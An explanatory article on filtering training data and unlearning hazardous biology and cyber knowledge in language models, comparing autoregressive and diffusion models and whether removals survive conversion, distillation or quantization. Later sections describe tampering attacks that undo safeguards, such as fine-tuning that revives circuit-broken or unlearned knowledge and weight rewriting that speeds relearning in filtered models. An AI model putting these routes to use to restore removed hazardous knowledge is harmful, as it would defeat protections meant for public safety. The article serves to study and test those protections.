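# Data filtering and unlearning when a model's architecture or training objective changes

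## The basics of knowledge removal and changes of model type

Language models learn facts from their training text. Developers would rather leave out some of this material, such as private details, copyrighted passages, or knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Data filtering removes text on a chosen subject from the training corpus before training begins. Unlearning changes a trained model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) so that the model no longer shows the unwanted knowledge.

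Most of this work has dealt with autoregressive transformers, language models that produce text from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. These models now have serious rivals. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a model that fills in masked tokens instead. Its base version averaged 63.9 on eight standard benchmarks, slightly above the 63.3 of Qwen2.5 7B, a well-known autoregressive model of similar size, though the version tuned to follow instructions still lagged. A developer who switches to such a model, or rebuilds an old model into one, has to check whether the unwanted knowledge stays out.

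### One fact, from corpus to answer

The benchmark *TOFU* (2024), short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of questions and answers on 200 fictional authors invented by the language model GPT-4. One of them is Hsiao Yun-Hwa, born in Taipei in 1991, whose father was a civil engineer. No real document mentions her, so a model can learn these facts only from the benchmark's text.

Suppose a training corpus contains the words "her father worked as a civil engineer." When the model reaches "her father worked as a" during training, it computes a probability for every possible next token and gives "civil" a very low one. The training algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly to make "civil" more likely. After several passes, the association is stored across many weights and can't be read from any single one. When a user later asks about the father's job, the model uses its weights to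 process the question, and "civil engineer" is the most likely continuation. In *TOFU*, training Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the questions and answers raised the overlap between its answers and the true ones from 0.36 to 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. The overlap was well above zero even before this training, presumably because the questions give away much of the wording.

Filtering removes documents before the model trains on them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for biology text with possible weapons uses. A keyword list lets through every document with fewer than two matches, which covers about 92% of the pretraining corpus. A small classifier then identifies which of the remaining documents are about the subject. The strictest version skips the classifier and drops everything the keyword list catches. Real filters miss documents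 that state a fact in unexpected words, so the model may still learn associations that a perfect filter would have kept out of its weights. The filtered models in the study also answered biology questions well when the prompt contained the relevant passage.

Unlearning is applied after the model has learned the association. The developer assembles a forget set (here, the questions about Hsiao) and a retain set (questions about the other authors), then trains the model a little further to make it forget the first set and retain the second. Experiments are needed to determine whether this erases the association or only prevents the model from using it to answer.

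### Two training losses

Training means lowering a number, the loss, that measures how badly the model predicts its training text. For an autoregressive model with weights $\theta$ and a text $x$ of $L$ tokens, the next-token loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta\left(x^i \mid x^1,\dots,x^{i-1}\right)\right].$$

Each term in the sum is the negative log probability that the model assigns to the true token, given everything before it. The term is close to zero when the model confidently predicts the true token, and large when it confidently predicts a different one.

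In a transformer, each position in the text draws information from other positions through attention. Autoregressive transformers use causal attention, in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, because otherwise the model could copy the token it has to predict. From the sentence "Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father was a civil engineer", causal training therefore teaches the model to predict the profession from the name, but not the name from the profession. As a result, autoregressive models often fail to recall facts when asked about them in the opposite order from the training text, a weakness known as the reversal curse.

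A masked diffusion language model learns from a different exercise. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, introduced the best-known example, the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA. For each training text $x$ the algorithm draws a mask ratio $t$ at random between 0 and 1, replaces each token by a mask symbol with probability $t$, and trains the model to recover the hidden tokens from the damaged text $\tilde{x}$:

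$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,H}\left[\sum_{i\in H}\frac{-\log p_\theta\left(x^i\mid \tilde{x}\right)}{t}\right].$$

Here $H$ is the set of masked positions, so visible tokens add nothing to the loss. The factor $1/t$ corrects for the size of $H$. With ten tokens and $t=0.2$, the algorithm masks two on average and weights each by 5; with $t=0.8$, it masks eight and weights each by 1.25. Without this factor, heavily masked texts would dominate training. As *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) explains, the weighting also makes the loss an unbiased estimate of a bound on the text's likelihood. A bound is weaker than the likelihood, which makes the two kinds of model harder to compare.

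LLaDA is also a transformer, but its attention is bidirectional rather than causal, so it predicts a masked word from the words on both sides. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) likens LLaDA's attention to that of BERT, an older model for filling in blanks, and contrasts both with GPT models, which use only the preceding words. Because masks can fall anywhere, they sometimes hide the profession in the sentence about Hsiao's father and sometimes the name, so LLaDA is trained to predict each from the other. LLaDA did better than the much stronger GPT-4o on a test of completing poems in reverse.

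A masked diffusion language model starts generating from a fully masked answer. It predicts every position at once, keeps its most confident predictions, masks the rest again and repeats. In *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) traced this process for a question asking for Hsiao's name. Words already in the question appeared early, while the name, which had to come from the weights, appeared late, after the frame of the sentence was in place. An autoregressive model generates a fact after one particular string of earlier words, but a diffusion model may generate it from many different partly finished answers, and a removal has to hold in all of them.

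State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, change the architecture but usually keep the next-token loss, which shows that architecture and training objective can change independently. These models update a fixed-size state with each new token and predict the next token from that state, rather than attending to all earlier tokens.

### Three unlearning objectives

Write $F$ for the forget set, $R$ for the retain set, and $\mathcal{L}_F$ and $\mathcal{L}_R$ for the model's average loss on each. Gradient difference, one of the oldest methods, minimizes

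$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}}(\theta) = -\mathcal{L}_F(\theta)+\mathcal{L}_R(\theta).$$

The minus sign reverses ordinary training on the forget set and lowers the probability of "civil engineer", while the retain term protects the facts about the other authors. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, still lists the method among the widely adopted baselines. Its weakness is that the forget term has no lower bound, so the optimizer may keep damaging the model long after the fact has stopped appearing. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, removed facts about real people from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with this method. The model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a general trivia test, fell from 51% to 7%.

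Their alternative, maximum entropy, gives the forget term a definite target. For every token position in the forget set, it pulls the predicted distribution $P_i$ towards the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$, under which each of the $K$ tokens in the vocabulary has probability $1/K$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathrm{KL}\left(P_i\,\|\,\mathcal{U}\right)\right]+\mathcal{L}_R(\theta).$$

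The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it equals $\log K$ minus the entropy of $P_i$, so it reaches its minimum of zero when the model assigns equal probability to all $K$ options. Yuan and colleagues weight the forget term to control the strength of unlearning. With this objective, the same Llama model kept 49% on TriviaQA.

The third objective, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning or RMU, comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, and leaves the outputs out of the formula altogether. It works on the activations $h_\theta$, the vectors of numbers that one chosen layer of the network passes on for each token:

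$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{F}\left\|h_\theta-c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left\|h_\theta-h_{\text{orig}}\right\|^2.$$

The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets how far to push the activations along it, $h_{\text{orig}}$ denotes the original model's activations, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The activations on forget-set text become large and meaningless, and later layers cannot use them, while those on retain-set text stay where they were. The LessWrong post *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* describes the first effect as scrambling. Li and colleagues found that updating three neighbouring layers was enough to produce it, which leaves most of the network unchanged.

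All three objectives can be defined for other kinds of model, but that does not guarantee they still work. Gradient difference needs a loss, and the masked-diffusion loss can replace the next-token loss. Maximum entropy needs a predicted distribution, which a diffusion model produces at each masked position. This objective is a special case of the masked diffusion unlearning that Lee, Jeong and colleagues propose. RMU needs only activations.

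### Four kinds of change

People use "moving to a new model" to describe quite different operations. The effect on removed knowledge depends on what passes from the old model to the new one.

| Change | Starting weights | What the new model learns from | How removed knowledge could return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Random | The corpus | Text that the filter missed, or that nobody filtered |
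| Conversion | The old model's | Further text, often under a new loss | Traces in the old weights; the further text |
| Distillation into new weights | Random | The old model's outputs | Whatever those outputs still reveal |
| Quantization | The old model's, rounded | Nothing | Traces in the old weights |

When a developer trains a new model from scratch, only the corpus carries over from the old one. If the developer used unlearning to remove Hsiao's biography from the old model but trains the new one on the same unfiltered text, the new model will learn the biography again, however well the unlearning worked. A filtered corpus can be reused to train any number of models.

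Diffusion language models can be trained from scratch or converted from an existing model by reusing its weights. Nie, Min and colleagues trained theirs from scratch on 12 trillion tokens. The developers of another model, Dream, started from Qwen2.5, which had already been trained autoregressively on 18 trillion tokens. Diffusion training added 0.6 trillion, about 3% of the total, so most of Dream's knowledge presumably dates from before the change of objective.

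In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to text. If the student starts from random weights, the teacher's outputs are its only link to the teacher. Some developers instead start the student from an existing model's weights, which is closer to conversion. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer digits, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16, to save memory. It involves no training and leaves the architecture and objective unchanged, but it changes every weight slightly. This matters because unlearning may also have changed the weights only slightly.

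### Whether the method works and whether the removal survives

To test whether an unlearning method works on a new kind of model, a team can run gradient difference on a diffusion model that knows about Hsiao and check whether the knowledge disappears. Another team can test whether an existing removal survives by converting an autoregressive model that has already unlearned Hsiao into a diffusion model and checking whether the knowledge returns. A method can succeed in one experiment and fail in the other. For example, gradient difference might work well on diffusion models but leave traces in an autoregressive model that would let a few billion tokens of conversion training restore the knowledge.

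Filtering experiments divide in the same way. Training a diffusion model from scratch on filtered text tests whether filtering works for that type of model. Converting a model trained on a filtered corpus tests whether the effect of filtering survives the conversion, and the result will depend heavily on the conversion text. If that text mentions Hsiao, the converted model could have learned about her there, so its knowledge of her isn't evidence about the old weights. A fair survival experiment therefore also needs a model that never held the knowledge and went through the same conversion on the same text.

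### Measuring removal

The usual test for hazardous subjects is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark by Li and colleagues. Its multiple-choice questions cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and are closely related to dangerous knowledge but don't contain it. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions, each with four answer choices, so blind guessing scores 25%. RMU lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, from 63.7% to 31.2% and its cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by one point.

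A model can score above chance on the biology questions without knowing the answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they also tested on 868 questions that other models could not guess from the options alone, and scored answers one at a time without showing the alternatives. A model that knew no virology but was otherwise intact could beat 31% by picking long answers, so a score that low may reflect disruption to the model as much as missing knowledge.

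Another measure is the loss on text from the forget set, which is higher when the model predicts that text less well. *TOFU* adds a finer measure, the truth ratio, which divides the probability of wrong answers by that of a reworded correct answer. It can detect when a model no longer gives the original wording but still favours the correct answer. The next-token loss is the exact negative logarithm of a text's likelihood, while the masked-diffusion loss is only an upper limit on it, so a higher loss for the diffusion model need not mean less knowledge. Multiple-choice scores also depend on the scoring rule. When Nie, Min and colleagues switched from a likelihood-based rule to one based on the model's confidence, the same diffusion model gained 2.3 points on one benchmark and 0.6 on another.

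Relearning tests measure how much fine-tuning (further training on a small, chosen dataset) it takes to bring the knowledge back. Researchers report the amount in steps (single updates of the weights), tokens or computing time. Step counts alone can mislead, since one step may process a few sentences or a whole book. The heaviest relearning test in *Deep Ignorance* ran for about 10,000 steps, which took 305 million tokens and about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. Any competent model will eventually learn a subject given enough text, so the amount of fine-tuning means little without a comparison. The natural comparison is with an oracle, a model trained on a corpus from which developers removed the subject completely.

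Relearning tests are necessary because a low score can have several causes. Li and colleagues point out that a model may still have knowledge that it doesn't use in its answers. To check for this, they trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answers from the activations of their RMU models, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. But *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) lists studies in which other methods recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge. These methods were relearning, quantization, and even fine-tuning on unrelated tasks.

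Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) give the cleanest demonstration in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an oracle of the same design on the English half alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs on both languages until the difference was close to zero. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean text for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned Korean significantly faster than the oracle.

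## What theory predicts

The oracle in the Korean experiment was trained only on English text, so it had to learn Korean from scratch. A different architecture or loss would not have given it any knowledge of Korean. The theoretical case for filtering is that this holds for any kind of model, because a model can store only what its training inputs contain. Unlearning offers no such guarantee because it starts with weights that already hold the knowledge.

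### An upper limit on stored knowledge

Let $S$ stand for the facts about a subject, $C$ for the training corpus, $\theta_0$ for the starting weights and $\theta$ for the trained weights. Training computes $\theta$ from $C$ and $\theta_0$, with some random choices such as the order of the documents. If nothing else connects $\theta$ to $S$, the data-processing inequality gives

$$I(S;\theta)\le I(S;C,\theta_0).$$

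The mutual information $I$ measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the corpus, $I(S;C)=H(S)-H(S\mid C)$, where the entropy $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the facts before reading the corpus and $H(S\mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose Hsiao's father could have had any of 16 equally likely professions, so the uncertainty is 4 bits. A document that names the profession supplies all 4 bits, and one that narrows it to two equally likely candidates supplies 3. If no document gives any information about the profession and the starting weights are random, the right-hand side is zero, and the model can do no better than a 1 in 16 guess.

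The proof uses neither the architecture nor the loss. A causal transformer, a masked diffusion model and Mamba compute their weights in different ways, but the same limit applies to all of them. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which applies the inequality to updates of a model's weights, connects bits to correct answers through Fano's inequality. For a fact with entropy $H(A)$ and a model that errs with probability $P_e$,

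$$I \ge (1-P_e)\,H(A)-h(P_e),$$

where $h(P_e)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability. A model that names the right profession 90% of the time therefore needs at least $0.9\times 4-0.47\approx 3.1$ bits per father. If the corpus supplies only one bit, no choice of architecture will produce such a model.

The starting weights matter as much as the corpus. The facts in *In-Cell Learning* were synthetic and newer than the base model, so the starting weights could not contain them. A developer who converts an existing model can't be sure that its weights are also free of the facts they want to keep out.

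The inequality also sets only a maximum. Two models trained on the same corpus may fall short of it by very different amounts, so the choice of model can matter whenever filtering leaves some of the targeted information in the corpus.

### What the filter misses

O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models on 550 billion tokens. If 0.1% of a corpus that size were hazardous, it would contain 550 million hazardous tokens. A filter that caught 95% of them would leave 27.5 million, about one token in 20,000 of the remaining corpus, or roughly 200 books of 100,000 words each.

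The model would have room to store all of the leaked text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites estimates of 2 to 4 bits of stored knowledge per parameter, so a 7-billion-parameter model could store at least 14 billion bits. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token carries at most 15.6 bits, so the leaked text contains at most 430 million bits, about 3% of that capacity.

Rarity is a better protection. A model may fail to learn a fact if the fact's frequency or the model's size falls below a threshold, according to *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted invented facts into the pretraining text of 360-million-parameter models and varied how often each appeared. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.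 Suppose that 200 documents in the hypothetical corpus state a hazardous fact, and that the filter has a 5% chance of missing each one. About ten documents would remain, giving the model about 10 exposures in one pass over the corpus and 100 in ten passes. A fact stated in only 20 documents would have a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) of being removed completely.

However, real filters don't miss documents at random. They tend to miss texts that avoid the usual keywords, so they may leave most of the documents about some facts and remove all of those about others. Models can also learn from scattered fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 learned basic French from English documents with occasional French phrases. A language may be unusually easy to learn this way, because every fragment uses the same vocabulary and grammar, whereas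 a fragment about one laboratory method teaches little about another.

### Several passes over the same text

Developers who run short of text train on it repeatedly, and each pass presents the leaked documents again. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, measured the value of repetition by training 100 autoregressive and 100 masked diffusion models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 passes. They used a formula from earlier work on autoregressive models:

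$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1-e^{-(E-1)/R^{*}}\right).$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $E$ the number of passes, and $D'$ the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much. The constant $R^{*}$ determines how soon repetition loses its value. It is about 15 for autoregressive models and, by their estimate, about 500 for diffusion models. Applied to the 27.5 million leaked tokens, the formula gives these values:

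| Passes | Leaked tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens, autoregressive | Worth in fresh tokens, masked diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 million | 27.5 million | 27.5 million |
| 4 | 110 million | 102 million | 110 million |
| 10 | 275 million | 214 million | 273 million |
| 100 | 2.75 billion | 439 million | 2.5 billion |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 440 million | 13.8 billion |

After 21 passes, the diffusion model gains more from the leak than it would from a single pass over all 550 million hazardous tokens. The autoregressive model never gains that much from the leak, however many passes it makes. Twenty-one passes is plausible, since the 12 trillion tokens of training that Nie, Min and colleagues gave their diffusion model would make about 22 passes over this corpus. The filter still helps, because an unfiltered corpus would repeat twenty times as much hazardous text. The calculation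 is an extrapolation, because the formula describes the loss on general text when the whole corpus is small, and the leak here is a tiny part of a large one.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found a similar advantage with 1-billion-parameter models trained on 96 billion tokens, counting repeats. A diffusion model with 0.5 billion unique tokens performed about as well as an autoregressive model with 1.5 billion. The paper gives three reasons: diffusion models learn to predict tokens in any order, spend more computation on each text, and see many differently masked versions of it. When unique text was plentiful, the autoregressive models did better. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite findings that diffusion models can need up to 16 times as much computation to reach the same loss in a single pass through the data, so the equal values in the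 table's first row do not mean that the two kinds of model learn equally well.

Later work attributes much of this advantage to the training recipe. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traces it mainly to the random hiding of tokens, and reports that autoregressive models do as well or better with comparable regularization (measures that discourage a model from memorizing its training text). *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with much stronger weight decay, a form of regularization that shrinks the weights during training. With the usual setting, a 257-million-parameter diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60, against 3.88 for its autoregressive counterpart. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion loss is only an upper limit, so these two results are comparable. The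 gap between 15 and 500 is therefore probably due in large part to weak regularization of the autoregressive models. An autoregressive model trained on repeated data with strong weight decay should also learn more from leaked text than the table suggests.

### Facts learned in one direction

Mutual information is symmetric, so a sentence that links a name to a profession carries the same information in either direction. The reversal curse therefore does not come from a lack of information in the corpus. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain why diffusion models do better. In a one-layer model, a visible token $B$ at position $j$ adds

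$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

to the score of token $A$ at the masked position $i$. The weight $Y_{A,B}$ stores how strongly $B$ suggests $A$, and the attention $\alpha_{i,j}$ determines how much of that evidence reaches position $i$. With the position encodings that most current models use, word order affects $\alpha$ but not $Y$. Training on "A is B" with $A$ masked raises $Y_{A,B}$, and the model can use the same stored weight to complete "B is" with $A$. The proof covers one layer and makes assumptions about attention, though experiments on LLaDA and Dream agree with it.

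The advantage is only partial. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA-8B on 1,513 parent–child facts, all stated in the same order. The model correctly answered 92% of questions in the trained form, "Who is A's parent?", but only 47% of "Who is B's child?" and 25% of "Whose parent is B?" It also answered only 24% of "Whose child is A?", which asks for the same name as the trained question, so unfamiliar wording accounts for much of the failure.

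The next-token loss does not by itself limit a model to recalling facts in the order it learned them. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a 1-billion-parameter autoregressive model's success on reversed questions from near zero to 50% by changing the fine-tuning data. In *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion models could answer questions about new facts without seeing them paraphrased, while autoregressive models needed paraphrases. The difference disappeared when they trained the autoregressive models to restore a text from a masked copy in the prompt. A model may therefore learn more from a single document that filtering missed under either kind of masked training than under ordinary next-token training.

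An autoregressive model did better, however, at reproducing exact strings. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model of 1.1 billion parameters in the same way, then fine-tuned both for one pass on emails from the energy company Enron. They prompted each model with the text before 3,000 email addresses, allowing up to 10,000 attempts per address. The autoregressive model had at least an even chance of reproducing 213 addresses, and the diffusion model only 16. The test favours the autoregressive model because it was trained to continue a text from its beginning. Even so, diffusion models can evidently make better use of repeated text without recalling everything in it better.

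### Facts inferred from permitted text

Even a perfect filter leaves $I(S;C)$ above zero if the permitted text contains clues about the subject. Suppose a filter removes every sentence that names the profession of Hsiao's father but keeps an interview in which Hsiao remembers his father's drawings of bridges. A model could make a good guess at the profession, but it could not infer an arbitrary date of birth from similar clues. Hazardous science lies in between, because some of it follows from the general biology and chemistry that developers want to keep.

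The data-processing inequality is little help here because it gives the same value to a corpus that states a fact and to one that only implies it, however long the derivation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to an assumption of unlimited computing power. A learner with limited computing power does gain from deriving a consequence. AlphaZero, for example, learned strong chess strategy from the rules alone. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly argues that more computation can improve access to information but cannot add information beyond what the complete inputs contain.

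Finzi and colleagues also tested whether language models learn to infer what their input leaves out. In one task, a fixed rule repeatedly updated a row of 32 binary cells, and the model had to predict the result with some of the starting cells hidden. It succeeded, but the computation needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. In an easier task, the model saw a sequence generated from a set of probabilities and learned to estimate the ones that were hidden. The hidden values changed between examples, so the models learned a method of inference rather than particular hidden values. Finzi and colleagues argue that such learning occurs in likelihood-trained models generally, not only autoregressive ones. If so, whatever the architecture, filtering should work best at keeping models from acquiring arbitrary details and knowledge that takes a long derivation. It should become less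 effective for easily inferred facts as developers spend more on training.

### How unlearning could leave knowledge in place

A model's answers are computed from its weights, so the data-processing inequality applies to them too, and they cannot carry more information about $S$ than the weights do. They can carry much less, so a model can score low on a test after unlearning while its weights still hold nearly all their information about $S$.

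The product $\alpha_{i,j}Y_{A,B}$ from the one-layer model shows how this could happen. Suppose $Y=8$ and $\alpha=0.9$, so the stored association adds 7.2 to the score of "engineer". If unlearning reduces the attention $\alpha$ to 0.01, the contribution falls to 0.08 and the answer disappears, although $Y$ has not changed. Later training that restores the attention would bring the answer back, even if no training document named the profession. Unlearning could instead erase the association by setting $Y$ to zero. That change to the weights might be just as small, so the distance between the old and new weights can't show which change occurred.

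The losses used for unlearning give little reason to expect that it erases knowledge rather than blocking access to it. Gradient difference depends only on the model's outputs, so either change would satisfy it. Its retain term also favours blocking access, because it penalizes damage to any storage that the forget set shares with permitted knowledge. RMU's loss has no term for what is stored outside its chosen layer.

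Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. They found that it usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them, and that further fine-tuning on a related task can revive the hidden capability with few examples. Rathi and Radford go further, claiming that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. These are empirical claims about what training tends to do, so a sufficiently thorough unlearning method could be an exception.

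If unlearning suppresses knowledge with a small change to the weights rather than removing it, any new model that starts from those weights may inherit the knowledge, and quantization may even undo the change by rounding the weights. Distillation into random weights is safer because, by the data processing inequality, the student can learn from the teacher only what the teacher's outputs contain.

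### What conversion could destroy

Conversion might also damage the stored knowledge, through the new attention pattern or the further training. Knowledge that the new training text never draws on may fade, and the text is likely to draw on a suppressed subject less than most. But developers design conversion to preserve what a model knows. *Efficient-DLM* (2025) uses continued pretraining with block-wise attention to turn autoregressive models into diffusion models that keep strong accuracy. Overall accuracy doesn't show what happened to a suppressed subject, though, and the suppression may be more fragile than the knowledge it hides.

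A converted model that fails a test on the subject may have lost the knowledge, or may still contain knowledge that the test doesn't detect. It would help to convert the original model, which hasn't undergone unlearning, on the same text. If it also fails the test, and relearns the subject no faster than a model that never knew it, the conversion itself probably destroyed the knowledge.

### Predictions that experiments can check

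| Experiment | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Train different kinds of model from scratch on a corpus with no trace of the subject | All of them only guess at facts that permitted text does not imply | One kind does better than guessing, and no leaked text explains it |
| Train autoregressive and diffusion models on the same imperfectly filtered corpus | Recall of leaked facts grows with repeated passes, and equal regularization removes most of diffusion's advantage | Diffusion models recall far more after one pass, or keep a large lead under equal regularization |
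| Test perfectly filtered models on facts that permitted text implies | Scores rise with training compute in every kind of model | Scores stay at the level of guessing as compute grows |
| Fine-tune an unlearned model and a filtered model on the same hazardous-subject text | The unlearned model recovers faster, as the wrapper account implies | Both learn at the same speed |
| Convert an unlearned model and a filtered model on text without the subject | The unlearned model regains the knowledge, or relearns it faster afterwards | The two behave alike, although the converted original still has the knowledge |

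## Paired training runs on filtered and unfiltered text

Researchers measure the effect of filtering by training the same model twice, once on the full corpus and once on the filtered one. Such pairs are rare because each model needs a complete pretraining run. O'Brien and colleagues had a $476,000 computing contract for their runs, and their models are small by commercial standards. Rathi and Radford ran the other main study of this kind. Both teams trained autoregressive transformers and found that filtering keeps much of the targeted knowledge out of the model, but they give very different estimates of how much harder filtering is to undo than safeguards added after training.

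### A biology filter at 6.9 billion parameters

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and instructions. To build the keyword list, they used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the subjects of WMDP's biology questions. The list has 6,178 terms, some as broad as "bioinformatics" and "viral evolution". In a test on labelled papers and web pages, it flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

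The strong filter removes every document the list catches, which is 8.4% of the documents in the first stage of training and 9.4% in the second. The weak filter does the same in the first stage. In the second, a classifier reviews the caught documents and restores about half, so the filter removes only 5.0%. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones trained on a little of their text twice. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for a training run.

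| Accuracy | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP biology, without the easily guessed questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, answers scored one at a time | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The strongly filtered model does no better than random guessing when answers are scored one at a time, but it scores about ten points above chance when it can compare the options. It may have learned something from leaked text or from general biology, though test-taking skill probably explains part of the difference. On the 405 questions that three other models answered correctly without being shown the question, the filtered model still scored 49%.

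A low score could also mean that filtering had removed multiple-choice practice material along with the biology text. To check, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents that had passed the keyword filter. Both models gained about two points on WMDP, so the gap between them remained.

The team trained the unfiltered baseline only until it passed 50% on WMDP, whereas Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used model of similar size, scores 72%. Training for as long as commercial laboratories do would give a filtered model many more chances to learn from whatever the filter missed.

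### Circuit breaking and harmless fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that developers apply after training. It adds small trainable matrices at several layers, in this case six of the model's 32. On text about the unwanted subject, the matrices make the activations orthogonal to the original ones, so that later layers can't use the information in the originals. They leave the activations on other text unchanged. RMU works similarly. A second version of circuit breaking also trains the model against simulated attacks on its activations.

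Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the model scored answers one at a time. Circuit breaking also worked better when the prompt included 16 sample questions with answers, while filtering worked better on average against prompts that an algorithm had optimized to draw out the knowledge.

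Circuit breaking rapidly stopped working when the models were fine-tuned on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles not selected for biology content, while the filtered models' scores on the hazardous subject did not change. This is the study's most relevant result for conversion, which is also a long run of training on general text. It suggests that an autoregressive model protected by circuit breaking could regain the hazardous knowledge during conversion even if the conversion text contained no virology. A filtered model should still lack that knowledge, although conversion may change the objective and the attention pattern, and WikiText fine-tuning changed neither.

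### Fine-tuning on the removed subject

In their heaviest tampering test, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models for two passes over the WMDP forget set, a collection of 24,453 biology papers. They ran the test four times, twice updating all the weights and twice training only small added matrices. The filtered models resisted it better than models protected by circuit breaking. Filtering did worse than circuit breaking only against direct attacks on the activations, and only on multiple-choice questions.

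The paper plots accuracy during fine-tuning but gives no figures for how much knowledge had returned by the end. The 10,000 steps are the length of the test, not the point at which the filtered models caught up with the unfiltered one. The claim that filtering is more than ten times as durable seems to be based on comparing this length with the few hundred steps or fewer that undid earlier safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands. They expect suitable text, which may cost tens of thousands of dollars to assemble, to be harder to get than computing time.

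In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues tested the same models again. They fine-tuned the strongly filtered and unfiltered versions on WMDP biology questions for 293 updates and measured accuracy on questions they had held back. They then rewrote the weights in mathematically equivalent forms, which give exactly the same answers but change by a different amount with each training step.

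| Model | Held-out accuracy after 293 updates |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the durability in the original study is an artifact of how the weights were written. Their results don't quite support this. The rewritten filtered model still finished six points behind the unfiltered one, and the unfiltered model might also learn faster if its weights were written in some other form. Training on benchmark questions also teaches a model how to answer such questions, so some of the gain may not reflect knowledge of biology. Still, 54.0% is about what the unfiltered model scored on the full benchmark before any fine-tuning, so by this measure a short attack may have recovered most of the performance lost to filtering.

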